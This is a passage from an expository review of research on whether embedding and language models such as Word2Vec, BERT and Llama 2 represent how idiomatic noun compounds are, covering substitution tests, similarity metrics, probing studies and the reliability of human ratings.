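If A is the true synonym and B is the word-by-word version, a positive Affinity means that the model favours the phrase with the right meaning. Scaled Similarity treats the similarity of a random phrase as the zero point and stretches what remains to a maximum of 1:

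Scaled(A | compound) = [sim(A, compound) − sim(random, compound)] / [1 − sim(random, compound)]

They averaged this score over the sentences for each compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "eager beaver" a cosine of 0.80 with "hard worker", 0.85 with "restless rodent" and 0.75 with a random phrase. All three cosines look high. The Affinity for the true synonym over the word-by-word version is 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05, which means the model represents "eager beaver" as closer to "restless rodent" than to "hard worker". The Scaled Similarity is (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20 for "hard worker" and (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40 for "restless rodent".

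Scaled Similarity can exaggerate small differences when even random phrases have similar vectors. Random phrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with English compounds in multilingual BERT and 0.63 in Llama 2, so the formula multiplies differences by about 8 and about 3, respectively. Scores can fall below −1, as they do for some of the study's examples.

### Results from Word2Vec to Llama 2

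He and colleagues compared phrase vectors from eight models, including the static models Word2Vec and GloVe. ELMo is an early contextual model built on recurrent networks, DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and Sentence-BERT is BERT trained further to compare sentences. The largest and newest model was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023. The table gives the average cosines for English natural sentences, followed by the correlation (ρ) between those cosines and human ratings of compositionality. "n.s." marks correlations that were not significant.

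| Model | Cosine, true synonym | Cosine, synonyms of each word | Cosine, random phrase | ρ, true synonym | ρ, synonyms of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.62 | n.s. |
| GloVe | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ELMo | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 | n.s. |
| Sentence-BERT, multilingual | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.66 | n.s. |
| BERT, English | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.39 | −0.40 |
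| BERT, multilingual | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT, multilingual | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

True synonyms were hardly any closer to the compounds than word-by-word synonyms or random phrases were. Their average Affinity was between −0.04 and 0.02 over word-by-word synonyms in every model, and between −0.01 and 0.07 over random phrases. (He and colleagues don't explain why these averages are about half the size of the differences between the cosines in the table.) In multilingual BERT, a compound was about as close to a random phrase as to its own synonym.

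The correlations mostly differ from those expected of a model that follows the meaning. Similarity to the true synonym should be high at every level of compositionality, but it rose with compositionality in all eight models (ρ = 0.39 for BERT and 0.36 for Llama 2). Similarity to the word-by-word synonym should have risen with compositionality, but the correlations were weak or absent, and in English BERT the correlation was negative. The Portuguese results were similar. The correlation for true synonyms was 0.57 in BERT and 0.37 in Llama 2, and for word-by-word synonyms it was 0.17 in BERT and not significant in Llama 2.

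He and colleagues found that Affinity was highest for compositional compounds, lower for partly compositional ones and lowest for idiomatic ones. The near-zero average therefore does not mask a preference for true synonyms among idiomatic compounds, where that preference would matter. In BERT, "video game" had the highest Affinity (0.44), and "parking lot" also scored high (0.40). The highest-ranked idiomatic compound, "box office", came 53rd. Seven of the ten lowest were idiomatic, including "agony aunt" at −0.29.

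Overall, the results for Word2Vec and GloVe look as expected from averaging words, and most of the contextual models give similar results. This similarity supports the view more strongly than any single correlation does, because nobody disputes that static models follow the component words.

Raw cosine similarities made English BERT look less dependent on the component words than it was. A compound's similarity to random phrases should not have correlated with its compositionality, but in BERT this similarity fell as compositionality rose (ρ = −0.58). Idiomatic compounds were thus closer to random phrases than compositional compounds were, for reasons unrelated to what those phrases mean. Scaled Similarity takes this baseline into account. It raises BERT's correlation for true synonyms from 0.39 to 0.63, about the same as Word2Vec's 0.61, and the correlation for word-by-word synonyms from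 −0.40 to 0.19.

Scaling leaves Llama 2 almost unchanged, at 0.38. Llama 2 was also the only model in which English true synonyms had a higher average Scaled Similarity than word-by-word synonyms (0.19 against 0.09 in natural sentences, and 0.10 against 0.06 in neutral ones). He and colleagues emphasise that its scores are comparable to those of static models. This is true of the averages for true synonyms, where GloVe scored 0.22 in natural sentences, but GloVe scored slightly higher than that for word-by-word synonyms. The difference in Llama 2 is small compared with the variation between compounds, and far smaller than it should be in a model that represented the meanings well. Still, it makes Llama 2 the weakest case for the claim that all these models behave alike.

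Natural sentences did little to help the contextual models. Llama 2's ρ for true synonyms was 0.36 in natural sentences and 0.37 in the neutral frame. Garcia and colleagues also compared a compound's vector in a sentence with its vector when the model saw the compound alone. They expected context to matter most for ambiguous compounds such as "bad apple", which can mean a troublemaker or a rotten fruit. But the cosine for "bad apple" was only 0.06 lower in natural sentences (0.83) than in the neutral frame (0.89). The largest difference was for "engine room", which people rated 4.93 out of 5 for compositionality. Context changes these vectors, but the size of the change has little to do with how idiomatic the compound is.

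OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a model made for turning texts into vectors, came closer to the expected pattern, though He and colleagues could test it only on whole sentences. In English natural sentences, its similarities rose with compositionality for single components (ρ = 0.37) and for word-by-word synonyms (ρ = 0.21), and showed no correlation for random phrases, all as predicted. The correlations had the same signs in neutral frames and in Portuguese. The model departed from the prediction for true synonyms, where ρ was 0.41. Since shared words blur comparisons between sentences, it would be interesting to test the model on phrases alone.

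### The case of "grey matter"

He and colleagues took three sentences containing "grey matter" from corpora and replaced the phrase with alternatives ranging from a true synonym to a random phrase. The table shows the average cosine similarity between "grey matter" and each replacement.

| Replacement | Word2Vec | BERT, English | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brain" | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| "silvery material" | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
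| One component | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Random phrase | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

BERT nearly reverses this order. Its vector for "grey matter" is closest to a random phrase, then to "silvery material", and much less close to "brain". The Affinity for "brain" over "silvery material" is −0.23. He and colleagues also cite −0.40 for this compound as the lowest Affinity in BERT. The two figures may differ because the second comes from one of the three sentences. Crowding alone can't explain the result, because if it only pushed every cosine upwards, the gaps would shrink but "brain" would still come first.

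For "grey matter", Llama 2 scores "brain" well above "silvery material", with an Affinity of 0.12. Its score for "silvery material" is practically the same as for a random phrase, as it should be if the model doesn't represent grey matter as a greyish substance. Llama 2 also scores the true synonym higher for all six compounds that the study reports in detail, two from each class. For "eager beaver", it gives "hard worker" 0.66 and "restless rodent" 0.53, whereas BERT gives them 0.78 and 0.86. Six compounds can't outweigh an average Affinity of 0.02 over all 280, but they show that Llama 2's vectors sometimes reflect an idiomatic meaning that averaging the separate word meanings would not produce.

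### Whether the replacements are fair

Synonyms of compositional compounds often repeat one of the compound's words. Annotators paraphrased "music journalist" as "music reporter", while no natural paraphrase of "grey matter" contains "grey" or "matter". A compound's similarity to its true synonym could therefore rise with compositionality merely because the two phrases share more words. Garcia and colleagues found that 47 of the 50 English compounds most similar to their synonyms in multilingual BERT shared a word or part of a word with those synonyms, as did 49 of the top 50 in Portuguese. Shared words could also raise similarity for idiomatic compounds, as with "ghost town" and "abandoned town", which had a cosine of 0.95.

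A few of their examples show how much difference this can make. The Portuguese for "secret agent" is highly compositional (4.58), and its synonym *espião* ("spy") shares no word with it. The Portuguese for "sixth sense" is fairly idiomatic (1.4), and its synonym is *intuição* ("intuition"). Multilingual BERT gave the two pairs almost the same cosine, 0.81 and 0.79. People rated "brick wall" 3.79 for compositionality although the sentence used it figuratively, and its cosine with "obstacle" was only 0.64. These are individual sentences, but the argument depends on comparisons of this kind.

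He and colleagues removed every compound that shared a word with its true synonym from the dataset, then recalculated the correlations for all conditions. The correlation between compositionality and the Affinity of true over word-by-word synonyms fell from 0.58 to 0.44 in Word2Vec and from 0.57 to 0.42 in English BERT. In Llama 2, it fell from 0.17 and was no longer significant. The correlation for Llama 2's Scaled Similarity to true synonyms fell from 0.38 to 0.15 in English natural sentences, and was not significant in the neutral frame or in Portuguese.

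He and colleagues consider these results compatible with the original ones and attribute the drop to the smaller sample. That explanation is reasonable for BERT, where a clear correlation remains, but less convincing for Llama 2. A smaller sample makes it harder for a correlation to reach significance but doesn't by itself make the correlation smaller, although removing mostly compositional compounds could do so by narrowing the range of ratings. Much of the evidence that Llama 2 follows the component words seems to depend on true synonyms that repeat those words. He and colleagues say that the decisive test would use the full list of compounds and new synonyms that share no words with them, but annotators would have to supply those synonyms.

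Length may also affect the similarity scores. "Brain", "loser" and "representative" are single words, whereas "financial assistance" has two words, like the compound it replaces. If single-word replacements are more common for idiomatic compounds, and if the models' vectors reflect the number of tokens, true synonyms of idioms would look less similar for that reason too. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also gave "restless rodent" a higher similarity score than "hard worker", and both have two words.

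Some of the true synonyms are also loose. A wet blanket is someone who spoils other people's fun, which is not quite what "loser" means, and "eager beaver" suggests a slightly comic enthusiasm that "hard worker" does not. Idioms tend to have connotations that a short paraphrase loses, so even a model that represented their meanings perfectly might place them further from their synonyms than it places "economic aid" from "financial assistance". In that case, some correlation between compositionality and similarity to synonyms would be correct.

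The word-by-word synonyms have the opposite weakness. They are supposed to preserve the meaning of compositional compounds, but often don't. "Research lab" becomes "investigation workplace", "dinner jacket" becomes "appetizer costume", and "radioactive waste", with a rating of 4.58, becomes "dangerous rubbish". A person would hardly accept these as paraphrases, so a model shouldn't represent them as close in meaning to the originals, and the correlation with compositionality would be weaker than He and colleagues predict. Their predictions come from linguistic reasoning, and asking people how similar each replacement is to the original would show what correlations a competent speaker produces. Those correlations would be a fairer standard for the models.

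None of this justifies BERT's vectors for "grey matter". "Brain" is a good synonym and "silvery material" is a bad one, but a random phrase should not be more similar to "grey matter" than either. The poor replacements weaken the evidence from the correlations more than the evidence from the comparisons for clearly idiomatic compounds.

### Whether averages and cosines can show the meaning

He and colleagues say their test assumes that vectors approximate meaning, that a phrase's vector is a combination of its tokens' vectors, and that similar vectors, as measured by cosine, have similar meanings. If any of these assumptions is false, a model could represent an idiom's meaning and still do badly on the test.

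Some of these results are nearly inevitable because an average necessarily resembles the vectors being averaged. In a static model, a compound's cosine with the closer of its two components is at least 0.71 unless the two words' vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. The average of 0.84 that He and colleagues found for Word2Vec is therefore mostly a result of the arithmetic. Contextual models are less constrained, because "matter" can have a different vector when "grey" is removed, but their high scores for single components (0.85 in BERT and 0.83 in Llama 2) are still weak evidence about idioms. Averaging also loses word order unless the token vectors encode it, so some researchers test phrases with the words reversed.

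Averaging the word vectors poses an additional problem for Llama 2, which reads from left to right. Its vector for "grey" in "grey matter" can't contain any information from "matter", so only the second word's vector can reflect the idiomatic meaning, and averaging the two dilutes it. Comparing only the vectors of the last words might therefore give a better picture of Llama 2. BERT doesn't have this problem because it reads in both directions.

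He and colleagues tried several alternatives to averaging, such as taking the highest or lowest value in each dimension or joining the vectors end to end, and reported similar performance. Garcia and colleagues found that joining the vectors slightly improved results on the 273 English sentences where the compound and its synonym had the same number of tokens. In the versions of BERT they tested, correlations for word-by-word synonyms in natural sentences rose by about 0.06 on average.

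Garcia and colleagues got a larger improvement by giving each compound a single vector of its own, learned from up to 500 contexts in a large corpus and inserted into multilingual BERT with a method called BERTRAM. In English natural sentences, the unwanted correlation for true synonyms fell from 0.67 to 0.30, while the correlation for single components rose from 0.32 to 0.45 and the one for word-by-word synonyms rose from 0.21 to 0.39. All three changes were in the predicted direction. The improvement shows that the test can detect a better representation when there is one. It doesn't show that ordinary BERT had already represented the idiomatic meanings and averaging had hidden them, because the new vectors came from additional learning.

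He and colleagues acknowledge that neither Affinity nor Scaled Similarity fully deals with the effect of rogue dimensions on cosine similarity. They standardised the three most dominant dimensions in each model and recalculated the similarities to true synonyms. In English natural sentences, the new and old scores ranked the compounds in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.97 for BERT and 0.94 for Llama 2. The lowest correlation in any condition was 0.65, for whole neutral sentences in Llama 2. These results make it unlikely that rogue dimensions produced the correlation between synonym similarity and compositionality. But the check covered only true synonyms, so it doesn't show whether "brain" would score higher than "silvery material" in BERT after the same correction.

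Other measures might also be more reliable for crowded vectors. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), the measures that beat cosine on models with crowded vectors either compared the rank order of the values or added up absolute differences, so that a few large values could not dominate. According to He and colleagues, other distance measures gave qualitatively similar results, but the team did not publish the figures. No research group appears to have repeated the substitution test with rank-based measures, or with a model newer than Llama 2.

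The premise that vectors approximate meaning is the hardest to test. A model learns its vectors in order to predict words, so they need to encode which words are present as well as what they mean. "Grey matter" and "brain" differ in spelling, number of words and tone, and the cosine between their vectors reflects all these differences along with any difference in meaning. A low cosine shows that the meaning doesn't dominate the phrase's vector, but it is weaker evidence that the meaning is absent.

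A phrase vector that follows the component words can still help estimate how far the phrase's meaning departs from them. In English BERT, the Affinity of true over word-by-word synonyms has a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings, so a researcher could rank compounds by idiomaticity fairly well from how badly the model handles them. That ranking depends partly on synonyms supplied by people, but researchers have also predicted compositionality ratings from vectors without such help.

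## The view that graded information is present but missed by the tests

In 2021, Garcia and colleagues calculated a score from BERT's vectors that correlated at 0.37 with human ratings of 280 English noun compounds. Two years later, other researchers got 0.71 for the same compounds from a smaller version of BERT. Neither team trained its model further for these scores. The teams differed in which vectors they used and what they compared them with. This is the strongest evidence that BERT had information about degrees of idiomaticity that earlier tests missed.

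### Comparing a compound with its parts

Substitution tests, including those based on Affinity and Scaled Similarity, need replacement phrases. Another approach avoids them by comparing a compound's vector with a combination of its words' vectors. The two should be close if the compound's meaning follows from its words.

Cordeiro, Villavicencio and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Compositionality Prediction of Nominal Compounds*, applied this idea to static models. They first joined each compound into a single token, so that "snake oil" became "snake_oil" throughout the training text. The model then learned a vector for the compound from the contexts in which people use it, separately from the vectors for "snake" and "oil". The compositionality score is the cosine between the compound's own vector and a mixture of the other two:

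score = cos( v(snake_oil), β · v(oil)/|v(oil)| + (1 − β) · v(snake)/|v(snake)| )

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. β sets how much the second noun counts, and at ½ both nouns count equally. Suppose "snake" is (1, 0) and "oil" is (0, 1), so the mixture is (0.5, 0.5). If people used "snake oil" for oil pressed from snakes, its vector might be (3, 4), which gives a score of 0.99. Because they use it for products of doubtful benefit, its vector might instead be (−1, 3), which gives 0.45.

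For each language, Cordeiro and colleagues ranked 180 compounds by this score, compared the ranking with human ratings, and repeated the process for 228 model configurations. The best Spearman's ρ was 0.73 for English, 0.70 for French and 0.60 for Portuguese. In English, the best result fell to 0.68 with the first word alone and 0.56 with the second word alone.

These scores can't come from fixed wording alone. Cordeiro and colleagues found no significant correlation between the human ratings and PMI, so a model that tracked only how strongly two words are associated would have failed. Frequency is a more serious confound. More frequent compounds got higher compositionality ratings, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.38 in two English datasets and 0.60 in French, so a frequency count would do almost as well as the best French model. But in Portuguese the correlation with frequency was only 0.11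 and not significant, so frequency can hardly explain the model's 0.60.

Ordinary text therefore contains a good deal of information about degrees of compositionality. A static model can learn it if a researcher marks the compounds in advance, but a contextual model gets text without those marks.

### Early results from BERT

Nandakumar, Baldwin and Salehi (2019), in *How Well Do Embedding Models Capture Non-compositionality?*, compared several kinds of model and found that Word2Vec did best, while BERT and ELMo were "not adept" at handling non-compositional phrases. According to the survey by Miletić and Schulte im Walde, the study's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.60 (Pearson's r), depending on the dataset and method. BERT's best results were consistently about 0.2 below those of the best static models.

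Garcia and colleagues hoped that contextual models would "put the underscore for us", meaning that a sentence would lead the model to treat a compound's two words as a unit. In the study for which they collected token-level judgements, they compared a compound's vector in a sentence with its vector when the model saw the compound alone, and with the sum of the two words' vectors when the model saw each word alone. In English, BERT-large reached 0.37 with the first comparison and 0.16 with the second. In Portuguese, the best results were 0.27 for ELMo and 0.26 for Sentence-BERT, while multilingual BERT reached 0.19.

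The first comparison may penalise a model for representing an idiom correctly. If BERT encodes the idiomatic meaning of "eager beaver" even without a sentence, both vectors will contain that meaning and their cosine will be high, as it would be for a compositional compound. The second comparison is closer to the method that worked for static models, but it did worse. Giving each compound its own learned vector raised that result from 0.16 to 0.33, still less than half of Word2Vec's score.

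Garcia and colleagues also tested whether the vectors reflect differences in idiomaticity between sentences. People gave "firing line" an average rating of 1.25 where it meant a position exposed to criticism and 2.7 where it meant a position in an armed conflict. For each compound, the researchers checked whether two sentences had less similar vectors the more differently people rated them. The average correlation was near zero for every model.

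This test had little variation to detect. For about 86% of the English compounds, the average ratings of the three sentences had a standard deviation below 0.6 on the six-point scale. BERT did separate the senses of the two clearly ambiguous compounds examined, "brick wall" and "gold mine". The cosine between two figurative uses was 0.83, compared with about 0.7 between a figurative and a literal use. But the vectors varied most for compounds such as "big wig", which had the same sense in all three sentences.

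### A search through 41,496 settings

Researchers at the time usually took vectors from BERT's last four layers, as Garcia and colleagues did. In *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures*, Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2023) tested whether choices like this explained the poor results. They collected up to 1,000 sentences for each of the 280 English compounds from a web corpus of 9.6 billion words, ran them through BERT-base, and calculated compositionality using every combination of the following options.

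| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Layers: any single layer or run of neighbouring layers, including the input layer | 91 |
| Vectors to compare, and formula for combining the cosines | 19 |
| Combining vectors by averaging or by adding | 2 |
| Sentences of any length, or only those of at least 20 words | 2 |
| 10, 100 or 1,000 sentences for each compound | 3 |
| One score per sentence, then the average; or one pooled vector first, then the score | 2 |

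The options combine to give 41,496 settings. The vectors to compare were those of the first word, the second word, the whole compound, the rest of the sentence, and a marker at the start of the input that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence.

Across settings, ρ ranged from −0.649 to 0.706 and averaged about 0.14. A researcher who picked a setting at random would probably conclude that BERT encodes almost no information about compositionality. The best result is close to the 0.73 that Cordeiro and colleagues got from Word2Vec, although they tested only 180 of the 280 compounds.

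The best setting used the first layer and compared each word of the compound with the rest of the sentence. If *m* is the cosine between the first word and that context, and *h* is the cosine between the second word and the context, then

score = m + h + m · h

This formula measures how well the compound's two words fit the sentences around them, without using a vector for the whole compound. "Health" and "insurance" both fit a passage about health insurance. In a passage about second-hand furniture, "market" fits well but "flea" fits badly, and people accordingly rate "flea market" between the extremes (1.52 out of 5). When Miletić and Schulte im Walde kept the other choices fixed, every comparison that left out the context lowered ρ by at least 0.1.

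This may also be why early layers did best. In the first layer, a token's vector contains little information from neighbouring tokens, so the vector for "flea" should still mostly represent an insect. In later layers it contains more, which makes the mismatch that the score depends on harder to detect. The last four layers together never got above 0.248, the lowest maximum for any run of layers. The 2024 survey suggests a similar explanation, but it also reports that higher layers sometimes predict transparency better for compounds written as one word, like "flashback".

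The best ρ also rose with the number of sentences per compound, from 0.62 with ten to 0.69 with a hundred and 0.71 with a thousand. Sentence length and the choice between averaging and adding made little difference.

### Whether the best figure is inflated

Picking the best of 41,496 results inflates the correlation, because some settings happen to suit these particular compounds, but chance can account for only a small part of 0.706. With 280 compounds, the ρ of a score unrelated to idiomaticity varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Even if all 41,496 scores were unrelated to idiomaticity and independent of one another, the highest ρ would be only about 0.25. The scores are far from independent, so the highest ρ expected by chance is lower still.

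Several settings close to the best one also score high, at 0.706, and pooling the vectors before calculating the score gives 0.699 at best. When Miletić and Schulte im Walde drew ten new samples of ten sentences per compound, the results for a given setting typically varied by only 0.03. This check does not show how much the results depend on the choice of compounds.

A better check would be to choose the settings on some compounds and test them on others. Cordeiro and colleagues did this with Word2Vec, and the configuration that scored 0.726 on their 180 English compounds scored 0.733 on another 100. Miletić and Schulte im Walde used the same 280 compounds but chose and scored their settings on all of them together. The best BERT settings form a consistent pattern, so a held-out test would probably lower their score by a few hundredths at most.

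A bigger problem, as with Liu and Lareau's four-step scale, is that a score can have a high ρ without being sensitive to degree. A score that put every compound in the correct half of the ranking but ordered each half at random would have a ρ of about 0.75, higher than the best result from either BERT or Word2Vec. The overall correlation can't distinguish such a split from a noisy gradient, although cosines are unlikely to split compounds so cleanly and a noisy gradient is the more natural reading of 0.71. Separate correlations for idiomatic, partly compositional and compositional compounds would show whether the score also orders compounds of the same class.

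### Embeddings from Google, OpenAI and Mistral

Most of this evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 model. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT with three commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The paper tested six formulas for predicting a compound's vector from the vectors of its two parts, using 8,956 English compounds written as one word, such as "bookstore", "hotdog" and "dumbbell".

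Simple addition worked almost as well as the best formula, a linear regression trained on the compounds. The average cosine between the sum of the parts and the compound's actual vector was 0.85 for Google and Mistral and 0.61 for OpenAI's large model. Regression raised these to 0.92, 0.91 and 0.77. BERT had the highest cosine for addition, at 0.89, but mostly because its vectors are crowded together. Nagar and colleagues compared each set of cosines with those of random pairs of compounds, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. The commercial models scored at least 0.82 and BERT only 0.29.

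These averages alone support the view that vectors follow the component words. Nagar and colleagues invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut", which can't have acquired idiomatic meanings. With Mistral's embeddings, addition predicted the invented compounds only slightly better than the real ones (0.86 against 0.85). If the idiomatic meanings of real compounds changed their vectors much, the gap should have been wider.

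The evidence for graded information is in the variation around the average. In an appendix, Nagar and colleagues report Pearson correlations between the compounds' fit and several sets of human ratings, including transparency ratings for 629 compounds from a separate psychological study. A positive correlation means that addition works better for compounds that people find more transparent.

| Model | Transparency | Meaning predictable from the parts | First part keeps its meaning | Second part keeps its meaning |
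|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| BERT | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

All three commercial models show the expected pattern, but weakly. Even Google's correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in transparency ratings. The models also received each compound alone, with no sentence to provide helpful context.

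Nagar and colleagues attribute BERT's failure to its design, its training and the way it splits words into pieces. Their choice of vector may matter as much. They used the vector for the marker at the start of the input, taken from the last of BERT's twelve layers, but that marker and the late layers were among the worst choices in the systematic search. The same model can therefore appear to have no graded information or a lot of it, depending on which vector is tested, although the two studies also used different kinds of compound.

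Joshi (2025), in *The 'aftermath' of compounds*, followed up earlier work on BERT with 628 compounds from the same transparency study. Joshi estimated transparency from the average cosine between a compound and its two parts, and concluded that BERT reflects human judgements better than GloVe does. The correlations cited for this, 0.23 and 0.10, relate BERT's scores to word frequency and to predictability ratings, not to people's transparency ratings.

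The same tables give some reason to prefer GloVe. Human transparency ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with predictability and practically none with frequency (−0.06). GloVe's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with predictability, against 0.10 for BERT's, though they also correlated more with frequency (0.44 against 0.23). Joshi's other argument is that BERT's average scores for different types of compound (3.31 to 4.25) are closer to the human averages (4.04 to 4.93) than GloVe's are (1.62 to 3.16). But the scoring formula multiplies the average cosine by 3.5, so a model whose vectors are close together will get high scores whatever it represents.

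### What probing classifiers test

All the scores so far come from formulas that researchers wrote in advance. Probing classifiers learn a formula from data, so they can find information that cosines miss. The survey by Miletić and Schulte im Walde covers several probing studies, whose results are generally better than the early correlations.

Shwartz and Dagan trained classifiers on vectors from static and contextual models. The contextual vectors did better on every task, with accuracies of 80 to 90% on tasks about whether words keep their literal meaning. Accuracy was about 30 points lower when the classifier had to identify an implicit meaning, such as the relation between the two nouns of a compound. A mixture of top and bottom layers usually worked better than the last layer alone, which again suggests that tests using only the usual layer miss some information.

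Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher used probes to find where BERT gets its information about idiomatic use. They concluded that most of it comes from the expression itself and some from the surrounding words. Klubička and colleagues examined the vector and found that it encodes idiomaticity mainly in the values of individual dimensions and hardly at all in its overall length. Idiomaticity was slightly easier to read from the first half of the dimensions.

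None of these three studies directly tests degrees of idiomaticity. Shwartz and Dagan's literality tasks allowed only two answers, so a word that contributes part of its meaning had to fit one or the other. The other two studies concern whether an expression is idiomatic or literal in a given sentence, which is a separate question from how idiomatic it is.

The two kinds of information also seem easiest to find in different layers. The survey reports that accuracy in telling literal from idiomatic uses levels off around the fourth layer and tends to peak in the middle layers, whereas compositionality ratings were easiest to predict from the first layer. That makes sense if recognising a figurative use takes several rounds of mixing in context, while the compositionality score works best before much mixing.

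A researcher could test for graded information by training a probe to predict the ratings and then applying it to compounds it had not seen. The compounds must be new because a probe can memorise which expressions are usually idiomatic. In one experiment in the survey, a multilingual BERT trained to classify idiomatic uses was 84% accurate on idioms from its training data but 74% accurate on new ones. The probe should also have to outperform one trained on static vectors, since those already predict the ratings well.

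### Whether the model uses the information

The main objection to this view is that a model may not use the information a researcher can extract from it. A vector of 768 numbers records many incidental facts about a word and its surroundings, and a good enough formula can recover some of them even if they don't affect the model's predictions.

The best result from the systematic search is especially open to this objection. Its score averages over as many as 1,000 separate sentences, but BERT processes one passage at a time, so the model itself doesn't perform that calculation. The calculation uses the ordinary meanings of "flea" and "market", which BERT certainly represents, but it also uses a large sample of sentences containing "flea market", which the researcher supplies. The graded information could be mostly in that sample. Running the same comparison with GloVe vectors in place of BERT's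 first layer would show how much BERT adds.

The worst result, a ρ of −0.649, is nearly as informative as a ρ of 0.706, because reversing the ranking gives 0.649. The score measured the similarity between the context and the marker at the start of the input, and nobody would have predicted that this similarity is higher for idiomatic compounds. Only the human ratings show whether a higher score means more or less idiomatic, and BERT has no access to them.

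Still, the objection doesn't show that models ignore the information. In one experiment described in the survey, Dankers and colleagues gradually removed encoded information from a translation model, and the model went back to translating idioms word for word. This suggests that it had been using what they removed. But that experiment concerned figurative and literal uses, and the survey includes no comparable result for degrees of idiomaticity. So far, researchers can predict human ratings of idiomaticity fairly well from BERT's vectors and weakly from those of newer embedding models, but they haven't shown that the models use the difference in degree between "flea market" and "guinea pig".

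## The view that human ratings are an unreliable yardstick

Most of the evidence about degrees of idiomaticity in language models consists of correlations with human ratings. A low correlation counts against a model only if the ratings measure a single property and another group of raters would have given similar ratings. Psychologists who study idioms have questioned both assumptions since the 1990s.

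The doubts about human ratings grew out of the idiom decomposability hypothesis, which Gibbs and Nayak proposed in 1989. It holds that speakers share stable intuitions about how an idiom's words contribute to its figurative meaning, and that decomposable idioms allow more changes to their syntax. For example, "pop the question" is decomposable, and "the question was popped by him" still describes a marriage proposal. "Kick the bucket" is not decomposable and loses its figurative meaning in "the bucket was kicked by him". "Abnormally decomposable" idioms fall in between, such as "meet your maker", where "maker" refers to a deity through a metaphor. If speakers don't share these intuitions, the hypothesis is doubtful, and so is any test that uses them to grade a model.

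### How far raters agree

For *Descriptive Norms for 171 Idiomatic Expressions*, Titone and Connine (1994) collected judgements from 226 people, with groups of about 30 sorting idioms into decomposability categories. According to Mi and colleagues, fewer than half of the idioms got consistent judgements. Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf (2008), in *Processing idiomatic expressions*, also found that people had clear, shared intuitions about only a few idioms.

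Raters also disagree about properties other than decomposability. Nordmann, Cleland and Bull (2014), in *Familiarity breeds dissent*, had 44 native and 32 non-native speakers rate 100 English idioms for familiarity, knowledge of the meaning, literality (whether the phrase could also be used literally) and decomposability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.27, and the highest was for native speakers' familiarity ratings. Krippendorff suggested treating anything below 0.67 as unacceptable.

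Alpha is a strict measure for this purpose because it is lower when raters use different parts of the scale. Two teachers marking the same essays, for example, can rank them in the same order even though one always gives lower marks. A rank correlation between model scores and human ratings depends only on the order of the average ratings, so what matters is whether a new group of raters would reproduce that order.

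Hubers, Cucchiarini and colleagues (2019), in *Normative Data of Dutch Idiomatic Expressions*, show how much this matters. They split 374 Dutch idioms among 390 native speakers, so that 26 people rated each idiom. For transparency, alpha was only 0.20, but the reliability of the average ratings was 0.87, as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient. Both figures come from the same answers. A standard formula connects them, where α is the agreement between single raters, k is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average:

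R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With 26 raters and an α of 0.20, the reliability of the average rating (R) is 5.2 / 6, or 0.87. Individual differences largely cancel out in an average, so enough raters can produce a stable ranking even if they agree poorly. Hubers and colleagues estimate that a reliability of 0.85 requires about 20 raters for transparency and about 10 for familiarity.

Nordmann and Jambazova (2016), in *Normative data for idiomatic expressions*, tested this directly, though they drew the opposite conclusion. Two separate groups of 30 British people rated 100 English idioms for decomposability. Alpha was about 0.3 in each group, and they called agreement "extremely poor". But the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.906. The table applies the formula to their figures and to those of Hubers and colleagues.

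| Ratings | Raters per idiom | Alpha | Estimated reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch idioms, transparency (Hubers and colleagues) | 26 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| English idioms, decomposability, first group (Nordmann and Jambazova) | 30 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| English idioms, decomposability, second group (Nordmann and Jambazova) | 30 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Bulgarian idioms, decomposability (Nordmann and Jambazova) | 160 | 0.12 | 0.96 |

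Because the ratings are noisy, even a model that tracked the underlying property perfectly could not be expected to correlate with them above the square root of their reliability. That ceiling is 0.45 for a single rater, given an alpha of 0.20, and 0.93 for an average over 26 raters. Disagreement among individuals therefore does little to explain a model's correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 when the ratings are averages from a few dozen people.

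Average ratings can still be too imprecise to separate similar idioms. In *Sticking your neck out and burying the hatchet*, a study of idioms and bodily simulation, 31 people rated decomposability on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for four idioms ranged only from 2.13 ("sitting on the fence") to 2.71 ("sitting on the edge of your seat"), with standard deviations of 1.00 to 1.38. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so another 31 people might well have ordered the four differently. Even a good model would correlate weakly with the ratings if the test included only idioms of middling decomposability.

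### What the averages measure

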